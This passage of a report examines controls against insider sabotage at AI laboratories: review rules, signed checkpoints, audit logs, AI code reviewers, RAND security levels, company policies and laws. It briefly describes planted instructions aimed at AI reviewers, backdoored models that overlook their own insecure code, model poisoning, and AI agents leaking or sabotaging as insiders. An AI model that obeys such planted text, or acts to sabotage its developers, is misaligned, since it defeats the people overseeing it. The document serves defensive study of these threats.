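A laboratory worried about insiders needs both build level 3 and source level 4. A secure build platform will still build whatever a saboteur wrote if source control is weak. If the build platform is weak, someone could tamper with the program after reviewers have checked the code, even with strong source control, as happened at SolarWinds.

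Even the highest SLSA levels leave large gaps. SLSA acknowledges that it does not currently address collusion between two people, authors who trick reviewers, or reviewers who approve changes without reading them. It suggests that companies worried about collusion require more reviewers or more senior ones, but warns of diminishing returns.

### Who should be able to do what at an AI laboratory

Google says in its account that "iterative development of machine learning code" does not lend itself well to human review before deployment, and that it uses other controls instead, which it does not describe. This exception covers much of an AI laboratory's daily work. A researcher may start dozens of short training runs in a week, and waiting for a colleague to approve each one would slow the work badly.

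A reasonable compromise is to let experiments run without approval, but only on machines that cannot change other teams' files or write to the storage that holds release candidates. The shared storage at ByteDance had no such limits. Any run that will produce a public model should start from reviewed code. A good experiment can turn into a product, so researchers who want to release a model trained with unreviewed code should first have to submit that code for review or retrain the model with reviewed code.

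The table suggests how a laboratory could divide the work. It does not describe any company's actual practice.

| | Training code | Checkpoints | Build configuration | System prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Research engineers | The training job only | Release engineers | Model-behavior staff |
| Approve | Another research engineer | Evaluation and safety leads, before release | A named owner who did not write the change | A named owner from another team |
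| Build | Build service | Packaging service | Build service, which can read it but not edit it | Service that assembles the complete text |
| Sign | Signing service | Signing service, at every save | Signing service | Signing service |
| Deploy | Cluster operators | Serving operators | Build-platform operators | Serving operators |
| Read logs | Audit team | Audit team | Audit team | Audit team |

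The signing service is software that signs a file only after confirming the required approvals. Operators decide when and where an approved file runs, but cannot edit it. Research engineers can take turns writing and approving changes, since the two-person rule only requires two different people for each change. The audit team's separation should be static, meaning that its members should never be able to deploy anything.

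A start-up with ten engineers can't fill all these roles. It could combine writing and deploying, as long as a second person approves each release and someone outside the engineering team keeps the logs.

### Owners for build files and credentials that expire

Build files need named owners because they are often short, dull and easy to neglect. Even a reviewer who knows the product well may not notice that one changed line sends the finished program to a different place. The repository can list who must approve changes to each file, and block any change to the build configuration until one of its owners approves it. Each file should have at least two owners so that a qualified reviewer can check changes made by either one.

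The list of owners also needs protection, because an insider could add their own name to it and then approve a colleague's harmful change. Google handles the equivalent problem by treating every edit to a service's policy as a code change that someone else must review.

An insider can tamper with a build without editing the build file, by running the build with a different configuration. In one of SLSA's examples, an attacker starts an official build from a debugging configuration instead of the release one. The attestation lists the configuration, so a check at deployment can reject the program, but only if the company has written down which configuration it expects.

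Short-lived credentials limit how long someone can misuse access. A thief can use a stolen password or access token only until it expires, which could be a year or an hour after it was issued. A short expiry time would have made the Brazilian developer's login much less useful to the people who bought it. It does less against an employee who can request another token, but each request leaves a record, and the company can require a reason or a colleague's agreement for the most powerful tokens.

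To check that a build is reproducible, a second service repeats it and compares the hashes. This takes some preparation, because two builds of the same source code often differ even when nobody has tampered with them. For example, the program may include the time of the build or list files in a different order. Engineers have to remove these differences first, or the comparison will often raise false alarms and people will start to ignore them.

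### Signed checkpoints

Training is harder to repeat than a software build. A large run takes weeks, and thousands of chips adding numbers in slightly different orders can produce slightly different weights. A laboratory therefore can't easily check a model by training it again and comparing hashes. It can instead record where each checkpoint came from and detect any later change.

Every time the training job saves a checkpoint, the signing service can sign a record containing four hashes:

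record k = sign( H(weights k), H(code), H(data list), H(record k − 1) )

Here H is the hash function, k counts the checkpoints, and the last item links each record to the one before it. If someone swaps checkpoint 40 for a poisoned model, the file's hash will no longer match record 40. To hide the swap, the attacker would need a new signature and would have to replace every later record. Servers should refuse to load any weights without a valid record.

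Hashing a checkpoint takes little compute. If one machine can hash a gigabyte per second, it takes about 33 minutes to hash a two-terabyte checkpoint, while 100 machines hashing equal parts of it take 20 seconds.

As with software, a valid signature does not show that the weights are safe, but the signed record does identify the training code behind them. Engineers often compress the weights near release so that the model runs faster. This creates a weak point because compression changes the hash, so the original signature no longer matches the file. The packaging service therefore has to sign a new record that links the compressed file to the approved checkpoint, and the laboratory should run its final safety tests on the compressed file.

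### Break-glass access

Break-glass access lets someone skip normal approval when an emergency cannot wait for a reviewer. Using it raises an alarm and is subject to review afterward. At Google, a developer can override the deployment check with an emergency flag but has to submit a justification. The system logs the justification with a snapshot of the code and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. The daily check then keeps reporting programs deployed this way.

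An insider can abuse emergency access by inventing an emergency or waiting for a real one, when everyone is busy. Each use must therefore alert someone who is awake and able to reverse the change. The access should also expire within hours, and a person who was not involved should review every use. If engineers use emergency access every week, reviewers will come to treat it as routine, and the company probably needs to speed up its ordinary approvals.

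Many emergencies only require restoring an already approved version. A laboratory could let one person on call do this without using the break-glass procedure, since it introduces nothing new. OpenAI's return to the old GPT-4o would qualify, but its late-night edit to the system prompt would not, because the text was new. The laboratory would also need to remove versions with known faults from its list of approved versions. Grok's failure in July 2025, for example, came from old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use.

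### Audit logs and the people who keep them

An audit log records who did what and when, in a place where the people recorded cannot change it. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020, updated August 2025) describes several ways to protect logs. Companies can write them to hardware-enforced write-once media, store them on a separate machine with a different operating system, and require two people to approve the deletion of any entry. NIST also suggests rotating the approvers to make collusion harder.

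Hashes make tampering visible. Each entry in the log can carry a hash that depends on all the entries before it:

h(n) = H( h(n − 1), entry n )

If someone alters entry 500, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An administrator who controls the whole log could recalculate them all. To make this detectable, the company can send the latest hash every hour to someone the administrator does not control, such as an outside auditor. If anyone later changed an older entry, the recalculated hash would not match the auditor's copy.

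People who keep the logs should not be able to deploy models. An engineer who could do both could turn off logging, deploy an altered model and turn logging back on, or delete the entry afterward. NIST warns that people with privileged access may interfere with the records of their own actions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5*, which reproduces NIST's rule on separation of duties, applies the same reasoning to security staff: those who grant access should not also run the audit. When the roles are separated, a saboteur has to recruit a log keeper to hide the change, and a dishonest log keeper can hide someone else's act but cannot alter a model.

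Log keepers still need supervision, because logs can contain private conversations and reveal which systems the company watches least. The company should record who reads the logs.

Logs seldom prevent harm, because they record an act as it happens or just after. Google's network records showed what Ding had uploaded, but only once somebody searched them. A log can help prevent harm only when software reads it immediately and stops the action, and even a fast alarm allows some damage. If an altered prompt affects a million conversations an hour, an alarm that gets it removed within five minutes still leaves about 83,000 affected, and six million are affected if nobody looks for six hours.

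Logs can also deter misconduct, but only if employees know the logs exist and believe someone reads them. Logs will do little to deter a person who expects to be out of the country by the time anyone looks, or who wants the public to know what they did.

### What a second reviewer and fewer release rights are worth

An invented example shows how much these controls could achieve. The expected number of successful sabotage attempts in a year is

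N × p × m

where N is the number of people able to release software, p is each person's yearly chance of trying to sabotage a release, and m is the share of harmful releases that get past review. Suppose 400 people can each release alone, and each has a 0.1% chance of acting. With no review, every attempt succeeds:

400 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.4 a year, or one every two and a half years

If a second person must approve each release and misses 20% of harmful ones, the figure falls to

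400 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year, or one every 12.5 years

If the company also limits the right to start a release to 20 people, it falls to

20 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.004 a year, or one every 250 years

Cutting the number of people with access reduces the risk by a factor of 20, compared with a factor of 5 for review. Removing unneeded permissions is also usually cheaper than reviewing every release, so a laboratory should probably do it first.

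The last figure is too optimistic for most kinds of sabotage. The other 380 people can no longer start a release, but many of them still write code for releases. If all of them do, and reviewers miss 20% of their harmful changes too, they add 380 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.076 successes a year, and the total returns to 0.08. The limit of 20 protects against acts that require release rights, such as swapping a finished package, but does little against harmful changes to the source code.

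The example also assumes that the reviewer is honest, reads the change and acts independently of the author. Each of these assumptions can fail:

- **Collusion.** If a buyer has recruited both people in half of the attempts, the share that succeeds rises from 20% to 60%, and 0.004 becomes 0.012. An author who can choose the reviewer may also pick a friend, or the least careful person on the team, so the company should assign reviewers at random from those who are qualified.
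- **Stolen accounts.** If outsiders also have a 0.5% yearly chance of stealing and using each of the 20 accounts, attempts become six times as common and 0.004 becomes 0.024. A thief with two accounts can approve their own change. This is a realistic worry, since the TanStack attack infected two OpenAI employees' computers at once.
- **Careless approval.** If reviewers approve 70% of changes without really reading them, and miss 20% of harmful changes among the rest, 76% of attempts succeed and 0.004 becomes about 0.015.

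The 0.1% is also a guess, and it may change when the company restricts access, because an outsider who once could have bribed any of 400 people would now concentrate on 20.

### How much reviewers catch and what review costs

There is very little direct evidence on whether reviewers catch deliberate sabotage. The best-known test is the "hypocrite commits" episode, in which a researcher submitted security flaws to Linux disguised as ordinary contributions. An SLSA draft reports that two-person review caught most of the flaws, but not all. One episode can't establish a miss rate for a company, where reviewers know and trust the author, so the 20% in the example is an assumption.

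Evidence on careless approval is stronger. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined 2,870 proposed changes to the instruction files that tell AI programming agents how to behave, across 2,246 popular software projects. Like a system prompt, these files are plain text, and one new line can alter everything the agent does. Yet 71.9% of the changes received no substantive review. This suggests that people do not readily see plain-text instructions as needing review, which is a problem if a laboratory relies on prompt review to stop an insider. However, most of the changes were presumably honest edits, and a company can enforce stricter rules than a public project.

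Review also slows development. SLSA's *Threats and mitigations* reproduces an early version of its guidance, which left out one stricter review rule because of the "productivity hit" and described code review as already too burdensome for most projects. If a team merges 60 changes an hour, the main version of the code stays the same for only about a minute, so reviewers are always reading something slightly out of date. SLSA's remedy is to collect approved changes in a separate copy and merge them as a group, which gives reviewers and automated tests a stable version to examine but delays each change.

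A laboratory can reduce the time spent on review by reviewing fewer changes thoroughly. If its engineers make 200 changes a day and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers spend 50 hours a day, the work of more than six people. If only 20 of those changes affect build files, system prompts, signing or deployment, reviewing those thoroughly takes five hours. The other 180 could get a quicker look. Google makes a similar distinction, allowing looser policies for services that cannot reach sensitive data. An insider could try to do harm through the lightly reviewed files, so the laboratory has to check what those files can affect.

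### When AI agents write and review the code

AI agents can now produce code faster than people can read it. Banerjee and Aarne note that Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported that AI had written all of his code contributions in December 2025. Of about 200 developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with code from agents, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. Half required additional human review for high-risk changes. These answers are self-reported, so they may overstate how careful the developers are.

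The obvious response is to have AI review the code too. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) use the term "closed-loop AI review" for changes that agents both contribute and review, even if a person may also have reviewed them. GitHub made this easier in August 2026 by allowing its Copilot reviewer to automatically examine changes written by bots, including Copilot's own programming agent (GitHub, 2026). In September, it announced that Copilot's approval could count toward the number of approvals a project requires (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to particular files.

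An agent must not count as the second person for its own operator. If an engineer tells one agent to write a change and another to approve it, only one person has made a decision, even though two accounts took part. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, warns that many developers run agents with their own full permissions and accept the agents' actions automatically. Such an agent is better understood as the engineer's tool than as a colleague. SLSA also excludes agents as the second person, because its source level 4 requires two "trusted persons", which it defines as humans. It warns that someone who controls a bot's account as well as their own can defeat two-person review.

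GitHub already applies part of this rule. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, when a developer asks Copilot to write a change, that developer's approval does not count and someone else must approve it. A laboratory could undo this protection if it enabled Copilot approvals and let Copilot supply the missing one. A laboratory that enables them should at least prevent Copilot from approving changes to build files, system prompts and access rules.

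A review agent run by a separate team would be more independent. SLSA allows for a "trusted robot", whose identity and code no one person can influence. A change's author must not be able to edit the agent's instructions, choose its model or rerun it until it approves. The author could still hide instructions to the agent in a comment or a test file, because the agent has to read whatever the author wrote. If the same model writes and reviews the code, and someone has planted a backdoor that makes it write insecure code, it may also have learned to overlook that code in review.

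AI reviewers also seem to miss much of what people notice, at least in plain-text instructions. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* tested Codex, OpenCode and Claude Code against 1,962 concerns that human reviewers had raised about 468 changes. The agents found between 1.3% and 3.9% of them. Many of these concerns probably depended on knowing what a project needed, which the agents had no easy way to learn, and the test included no planted sabotage. The result is strong evidence against replacing human review of system prompts with AI review, but weaker evidence about ordinary code, where a program's behavior can be tested.

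The evidence on AI review of ordinary code concerns usefulness rather than security. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those from people. Developers may reject a correct suggestion because it is trivial, so the rejected suggestions were not necessarily wrong. An AI reviewer is cheap enough to run on every change, and even a low chance of catching a problem makes it worth running, as long as its approval does not replace a person's.

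Counting reviews is a poor way to tell whether people are still in control. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that changes written by AI often received no review, and that agents did much of the reviewing. Some of the human comments told the agent what to do next. A laboratory that counted those comments as reviews would be treating the agent's operator as an independent check on the operator's own work.

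Build files need particular care, because an agent's change can run before anyone approves it. GitHub normally waits for a person's approval before running automated build steps on Copilot's changes, since those steps may have access to passwords and other secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) announced a setting that removes the wait, for teams that want faster results. A laboratory could safely use the setting on machines that hold no secrets and cannot publish anything, but not in its release pipeline.

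An agent could also do harm its operator never intended. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) argue in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* that AI models with privileged access can leak or sabotage much as human insiders can, while most US government rules on insider risk still define an insider as a person. Their memorandum concerns government agencies, and much of its evidence comes from artificial tests. But requiring an independent person's approval works the same way whether the engineer gave the agent a harmful instruction, a thief took over the engineer's account or the model misbehaved on its own.

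Investigators would still need to know which of these had happened. If an agent works under an engineer's account, the log will show only the engineer's name. Each agent therefore needs its own identity, and each log entry should also record who started the agent, which model it used and what instructions it received. TODO Group (2026), which promotes good practice in companies' use of open-source software, describes a system that keeps the agent's instructions under version control and attaches records of human approvals to the finished software as evidence. Such a record would make it harder for an engineer to blame the agent for a change they had asked it to make, or for the company to blame the engineer for a fault in the model.

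## What AI laboratories have promised and what governments require

AI companies mostly decide for themselves which of these controls to adopt. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to a scale from RAND, a US research organization, when they describe how secure their models should be. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, and described five levels of protection for model weights, each meant to stop a stronger kind of attacker than the one before.

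### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures against insiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | A record of who opened sensitive files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Fuller logging, but insiders are outside this level's scope |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Background checks, two-person approval of sensitive code, limits on how many people can reach the weights |
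| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | A 24-hour wait before changes, logs that nobody can edit, much stricter screening |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Nobody works with the weights alone |

RAND considers insiders one of the biggest risks for a company at level 2. Such a company could truthfully report that it meets that level and still have little protection against its own staff.

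Level 3 is much more demanding. Nobody keeps permanent access to the weights. Up to 100 people may run their own code on them through a system that limits how much data comes out, up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. People with access go through extensive screening every six months. The company also gives outside testers an employee's login to see how much damage a disloyal employee could do.

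The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. RAND suggests letting each approved researcher take out 1 gigabyte a month. At that rate, one person would need about 83 years to copy a one-terabyte model, or about 21 years to take a compressed copy a quarter of that size. But 50 people working together could take the compressed copy in five months. The company therefore also needs to limit the total for all researchers, and RAND suggests 1% of the model's size a year.

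At level 4, any change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours for approval. The delay gives colleagues time to notice if someone has taken over several employees' computers and is using them to approve a harmful change overnight. A similar delay for system prompts would have delayed the Grok edit of May 2025, but it would also have delayed OpenAI's repair of GPT-4o, so a laboratory that extends the rule to system prompts still needs break-glass access for emergencies.

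Level 4 also calls for screening similar to the US program for people who handle nuclear weapons, and for occasional tests of employees' honesty. RAND admits that it is unclear how well such tests predict behavior. No company could reach Level 5 in 2024, and RAND thought that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure if more than a few dozen people have access to them, while others thought restricting access that much was unnecessary or impractical. RAND did not intend the levels as a standard for certifying companies, so a company that says it meets level 3 has usually assessed itself.

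### From weights to ideas

Designs and technical know-how, which Linwei Ding took from Google, are harder to protect than weights because they are in documents, conversations and people's memories. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply RAND's five security levels to techniques that make AI systems better or cheaper. The experts they consulted were most worried about human sources, including employees who accidentally reveal something in a casual conversation or a conference talk.

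The main remedy is compartmentalization, or dividing secrets so that few people know all of them. At level 2, managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it, and departing employees go through a formal exit process. Level 3 adds formal compartments, screening of new hires and software that flags unusual behavior. At level 4, employees report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and submit publications for review. Level 5 requires government-style clearance, bans remote work on protected ideas and may include living quarters at the workplace.

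Compulsory vacations and job rotation, a level 4 measure, could help against sabotage as well as theft because they can expose problems that a person has been hiding while at work. If ByteDance had sent members of the Goku team on leave in turn, with their access suspended, it might have noticed that the failures stopped while one person was away.

Compartments can weaken integrity because fewer people understand each project well enough to recognize a suspicious change to it. They also slow research that combines ideas from several teams. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts generally accepted that strong security is necessary and has a high cost, but disagreed about whether particular organizations should bear that cost.

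### No equivalent scale for integrity

Both RAND reports are about theft. The 2024 report explicitly excludes model integrity from its scope, and Banerjee and Aarne find no equivalent framework that maps the threats to integrity, defines security levels and gives companies concrete guidance.

Some measures against theft, including two-person approval, screening and uneditable logs, also protect integrity. At level 3, RAND recommends keeping a read-only master copy of the software that protects the weights and frequently comparing the running copies with it. RAND notes that companies could extend this check to other software to protect its integrity.

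Limits on outgoing data don't stop sabotage, because a saboteur needs to put data in. In one of RAND's examples, authorized users can upload code and data to a protected server freely, while the company restricts what comes out. This makes copying a model very slow, but uploading 250 documents to poison it could take seconds. A company's RAND level is therefore weak evidence of how well it controls changes to its models.

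Banerjee and Aarne propose that more than one person authorize each new model before it goes into use, and that someone independently verify that it matches the approved checkpoint. The company would also record who approved the model, what tests it passed and how it was meant to behave. The record of intended behavior would help investigators tell an unauthorized change from an unpopular policy. Banerjee and Aarne also want NIST to write a voluntary security framework and US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' defenses.

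### Which insiders Anthropic's standard covers

AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is Anthropic's set of protections for more dangerous models. Its security part aims to protect well against most attempts to steal model weights. The version that took effect on May 14, 2025 covers attacks by employees, but a footnote excludes many of the employees who could do the most harm.

The footnote covers "basic" insider risk, which comes from people with no access to systems that process model weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, meaning anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. It also excludes insiders working for a foreign state.

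Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard on May 14. Anthropic's public changelog (2026) shows that the earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an engineer who had access to the weights and no link to a foreign government was in scope before the change and out of scope afterward. Anthropic described the change as a minor revision. Eight days later, it applied ASL-3 to a model for the first time.

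Anthropic explains its reasoning in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). ASL-3 mainly addressed the danger that a model would help many people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic argued that those people would more likely get help by tricking the public model into ignoring its safety rules than by stealing the weights, and that few employees could steal them. A second concern was that AI systems would sabotage the company's work, which does not require stealing the weights.

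This argument is reasonable for those dangers, but it is less reassuring about an engineer who sells the weights to one capable buyer. The standard was also never mainly meant to address an engineer who alters them. The policy does not define "systems that process model weights", so it is hard to know how many employees the exclusion covers.

ASL-3 is narrower than RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop insiders with significant access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeat RAND's example of such an insider, a senior member of the research team.

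Leaving these insiders out of scope does not mean that Anthropic has no controls on them. In October 2024 it published a list of security plans, many of them already in place, that included:

- approval by several people, and compulsory code review, to remove permanent high-level access to the weights
- temporary access only, with a stated reason and another employee's approval
- review of infrastructure changes by the security team
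- central storage and analysis of security logs
- fake copies of the weights that raise an alarm if someone opens them

These are good measures, and several are close to RAND's level 3. But Anthropic called the descriptions non-binding, and they don't explain how it vets staff before giving them access.

The policy in force since July 2026 separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3. It also plans to log all critical development work, and have AI search the logs for worrying behavior by people and models, when AI can replace the company's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

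Under the industry recommendation for that point, which goes much further, a developer should be able to show that a malicious insider with the highest access, even the chief executive, could do little to cause a catastrophe, including by altering a model. Anthropic says it cannot commit to this unilaterally, because a company that paused to meet strict standards could fall behind less careful competitors. That is a serious objection to a long pause in development, but a weaker one to requiring a second person to approve every release, which might take a few hours.

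### What the other companies promise

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out its safety rules for models covered by the European Union's AI Act. It overlaps with OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework, which the company also uses for practices that go beyond what the law requires. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds a description of the safety reviews between research, staff use and public release. Those reviews could expose earlier tampering, but not tampering after the final review.

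There is some evidence that OpenAI's reviewers can slow a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's safety and security committee. Kolter said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for more information had held up other decisions. The quoted testimony does not give the reasons for the two delays, so it does not show whether they concerned security.

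Google DeepMind ties its promises to RAND's security levels. The September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommends roughly level 2 for models that could give serious help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks, level 3 for models that could speed up AI research, and level 4 for those that could automate it. Level 2 does not cover insiders, so the framework can recommend special protection for a dangerous model without recommending any safeguards against disloyal staff. Google's system for checking code before it runs already goes beyond level 2 in protecting against insiders.

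Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, published in February 2025, only a core research team may access a high-risk model. For a model with critical risks, Meta would stop development and allow only a small number of experts to access it. These limits do not settle whether one of those experts could change the model alone.

xAI's August 2025 framework sets the goal of preventing theft of critical model information by "a motivated non-state actor". It is unclear whether an employee counts as one. xAI had already dealt with two unauthorized changes to Grok's prompt that year, so a goal limited to theft missed the insider problem that it had publicly admitted.

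### What outsiders can check

The companies' frameworks are strongest as evidence of what the companies intend. Readers can see that Anthropic's policy changed in May 2025, but they cannot find out how many engineers can reach the weights today, how often someone uses emergency access, or whether a senior manager can switch off the approval rule.

Anthropic has promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. The reviewer will not assess whether those procedures improved safety. Anthropic's risk reports need a separate outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits important information, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, requests one.

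Reading a company's policies is a poor way to audit its protection against insiders, so an auditor should also examine actual releases. If a company made 1,000 releases in a year and 10 of them skipped the second approval, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have only about a 40% chance of finding any of the 10. Software can easily compare approval records and file hashes, so the auditor could check all 1,000.

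The auditor could also test with an employee's login, as RAND suggests. With the company's consent, a tester would try to send a harmless change to users without approval. If the change got through, the company would know that its approval rule was not being enforced. The test would need several kinds of account, including an administrator's and an executive's, because a control that stops a junior engineer may not stop the person who manages that control.

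### American and European rules

Governments have begun to turn some of these promises into duties.

| Rule | Insiders or unauthorized changes | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a plan that includes protecting unreleased weights from staff and outsiders | State attorney general, up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar plan, from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general, up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
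| EU Code of Practice | Background checks, training on insider threats, checks for tampering with training data | European Commission, through the AI Act |
| White House accord | Outside auditors, then minimum standards for internal controls | Voluntary |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is unusually explicit about insiders. It applies in full to companies that develop the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Their published plans must describe how they protect unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Unlike RAND's scale, this requirement covers both alteration and theft.

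The law lets developers choose their own controls. A developer could write a plan without two-person approval and comply by following it. But if the developer promises two-person approval in its plan, failing to carry it out can be a violation. This may give cautious lawyers a reason to keep the plan vague.

SB 53 also barely covers the last steps of a release. Its clause on unauthorized modification concerns weights, so it does not clearly cover system prompts or build configurations. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but tampering with weights counts only if it leads to death or injury. The Grok changes of 2025 would not have counted, because they affected a prompt rather than weights and no one has shown that they injured anybody.

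New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to bring it closer to California's law. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. That office could become important if it asks companies for evidence that their controls work.

The EU's Code of Practice gives the most specific instructions on insiders. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must name the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They agree to run background checks on employees and contractors who might gain access to unreleased weights, and to limit and regularly review that access. The code also counts a model that tries to sabotage its developer as an insider threat. A late draft made RAND's level 3 the minimum, but the final version lets each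 company set its own security goal.

Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, so it must find another way to show that it meets the Act's requirement for adequate cybersecurity. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million for one violation in California.

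The White House accord, signed in September 2026, may lead to the first outside audits of internal controls at several American developers at once. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

The companies will choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, which is awkward because the standards will determine whether auditors look at release permissions and system prompts or only at written policies. The accord itself carries no fine. If a company falsely claimed in public to meet the standards, the Federal Trade Commission could treat the claim as deceptive, but it would first have to find out that the claim was false.

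These rules all apply to companies. The law on individual saboteurs is not fully settled. Banerjee and Aarne note that the Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, prosecutors would probably use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but they know of no court decision on how it applies to an employee who corrupts a model using access the company gave them.

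### Protected reports, leaks and sabotage

Employees are often the only people who can tell whether a company keeps its promises. Suppose an engineer discovers that a manager turned off two-person approval before a release. The engineer could report it to the state attorney general, send internal files to a journalist or secretly damage the release to stop it.

SB 53 protects employees only for making a report, and only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The report can go to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give the person who reported a monthly update.

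The protection covers employees whose jobs include assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A release engineer might not qualify, but California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so people in New York depend on the state's ordinary labor law.

Evidence that supports a whistleblower's report may itself be a trade secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report suspected lawbreaking. That protection does not cover sending the same file to a newspaper. A leak to the press may still serve the public, especially when officials have ignored a warning, but it carries a much larger legal risk for the leaker and can expose the secret to rivals and foreign governments.

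Whistleblower laws do not protect sabotage, even when the saboteur is right about the danger. Someone who corrupts a checkpoint acts alone on their own judgment instead of asking another person to judge the evidence, as a whistleblower does. Separation of duties is supposed to prevent people from acting alone in this way.

Companies and employees can disagree about which of these has happened. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a June 2024 podcast interview that he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo criticizing the company's security. OpenAI later fired him. He said this was for sharing a document with outside researchers, which he considered harmless, and that the company told him the memo was part of the reason. OpenAI denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but other employees may have concluded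 that reporting a security problem is risky.

Monitoring and other measures that make leaks easier to trace could also frighten employees who intend to make a lawful report. An employee who is collecting evidence opens unfamiliar files, copies some of them and contacts people outside the company, much as a thief would. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development logs could flag both. RAND's level 4 for protecting ideas also calls for planting false information to identify leakers and reviewing what employees publish. How often such measures deter lawful reports at AI companies is unknown.

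Good security and protected reporting are compatible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower protection among their measures for level 2, before most of the intrusive monitoring begins. RAND's 2024 report recommends telling staff how to go outside the company, for example to the FBI, to report suspected illegitimate access that involves a senior official. Reporting channels may also prevent some sabotage by giving a worried employee another way to act, though none of the insider studies described earlier tested this.

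Anthropic's current policy lets staff report a suspected breach of the policy anonymously and choose among recipients. If the report concerns the executive in charge of the policy, a board member must be among the recipients. The company also promises in the policy not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

Secrecy can weaken such a system even when nobody retaliates, because engineers cannot point out a false claim about security if they cannot read it. In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to share complete risk reports with all staff who have ordinary clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives others a minimally redacted version. The company had grown and wanted to contain its most sensitive information, which is a sensible precaution against theft.

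A laboratory can reduce the conflict by keeping its reporting channel outside the systems that the security team monitors. Anyone who searches the logs for a particular employee should have to state a reason and get approval from someone outside that employee's chain of command. The system should also record these searches, so that a manager who tries to find out who contacted the attorney general leaves evidence.
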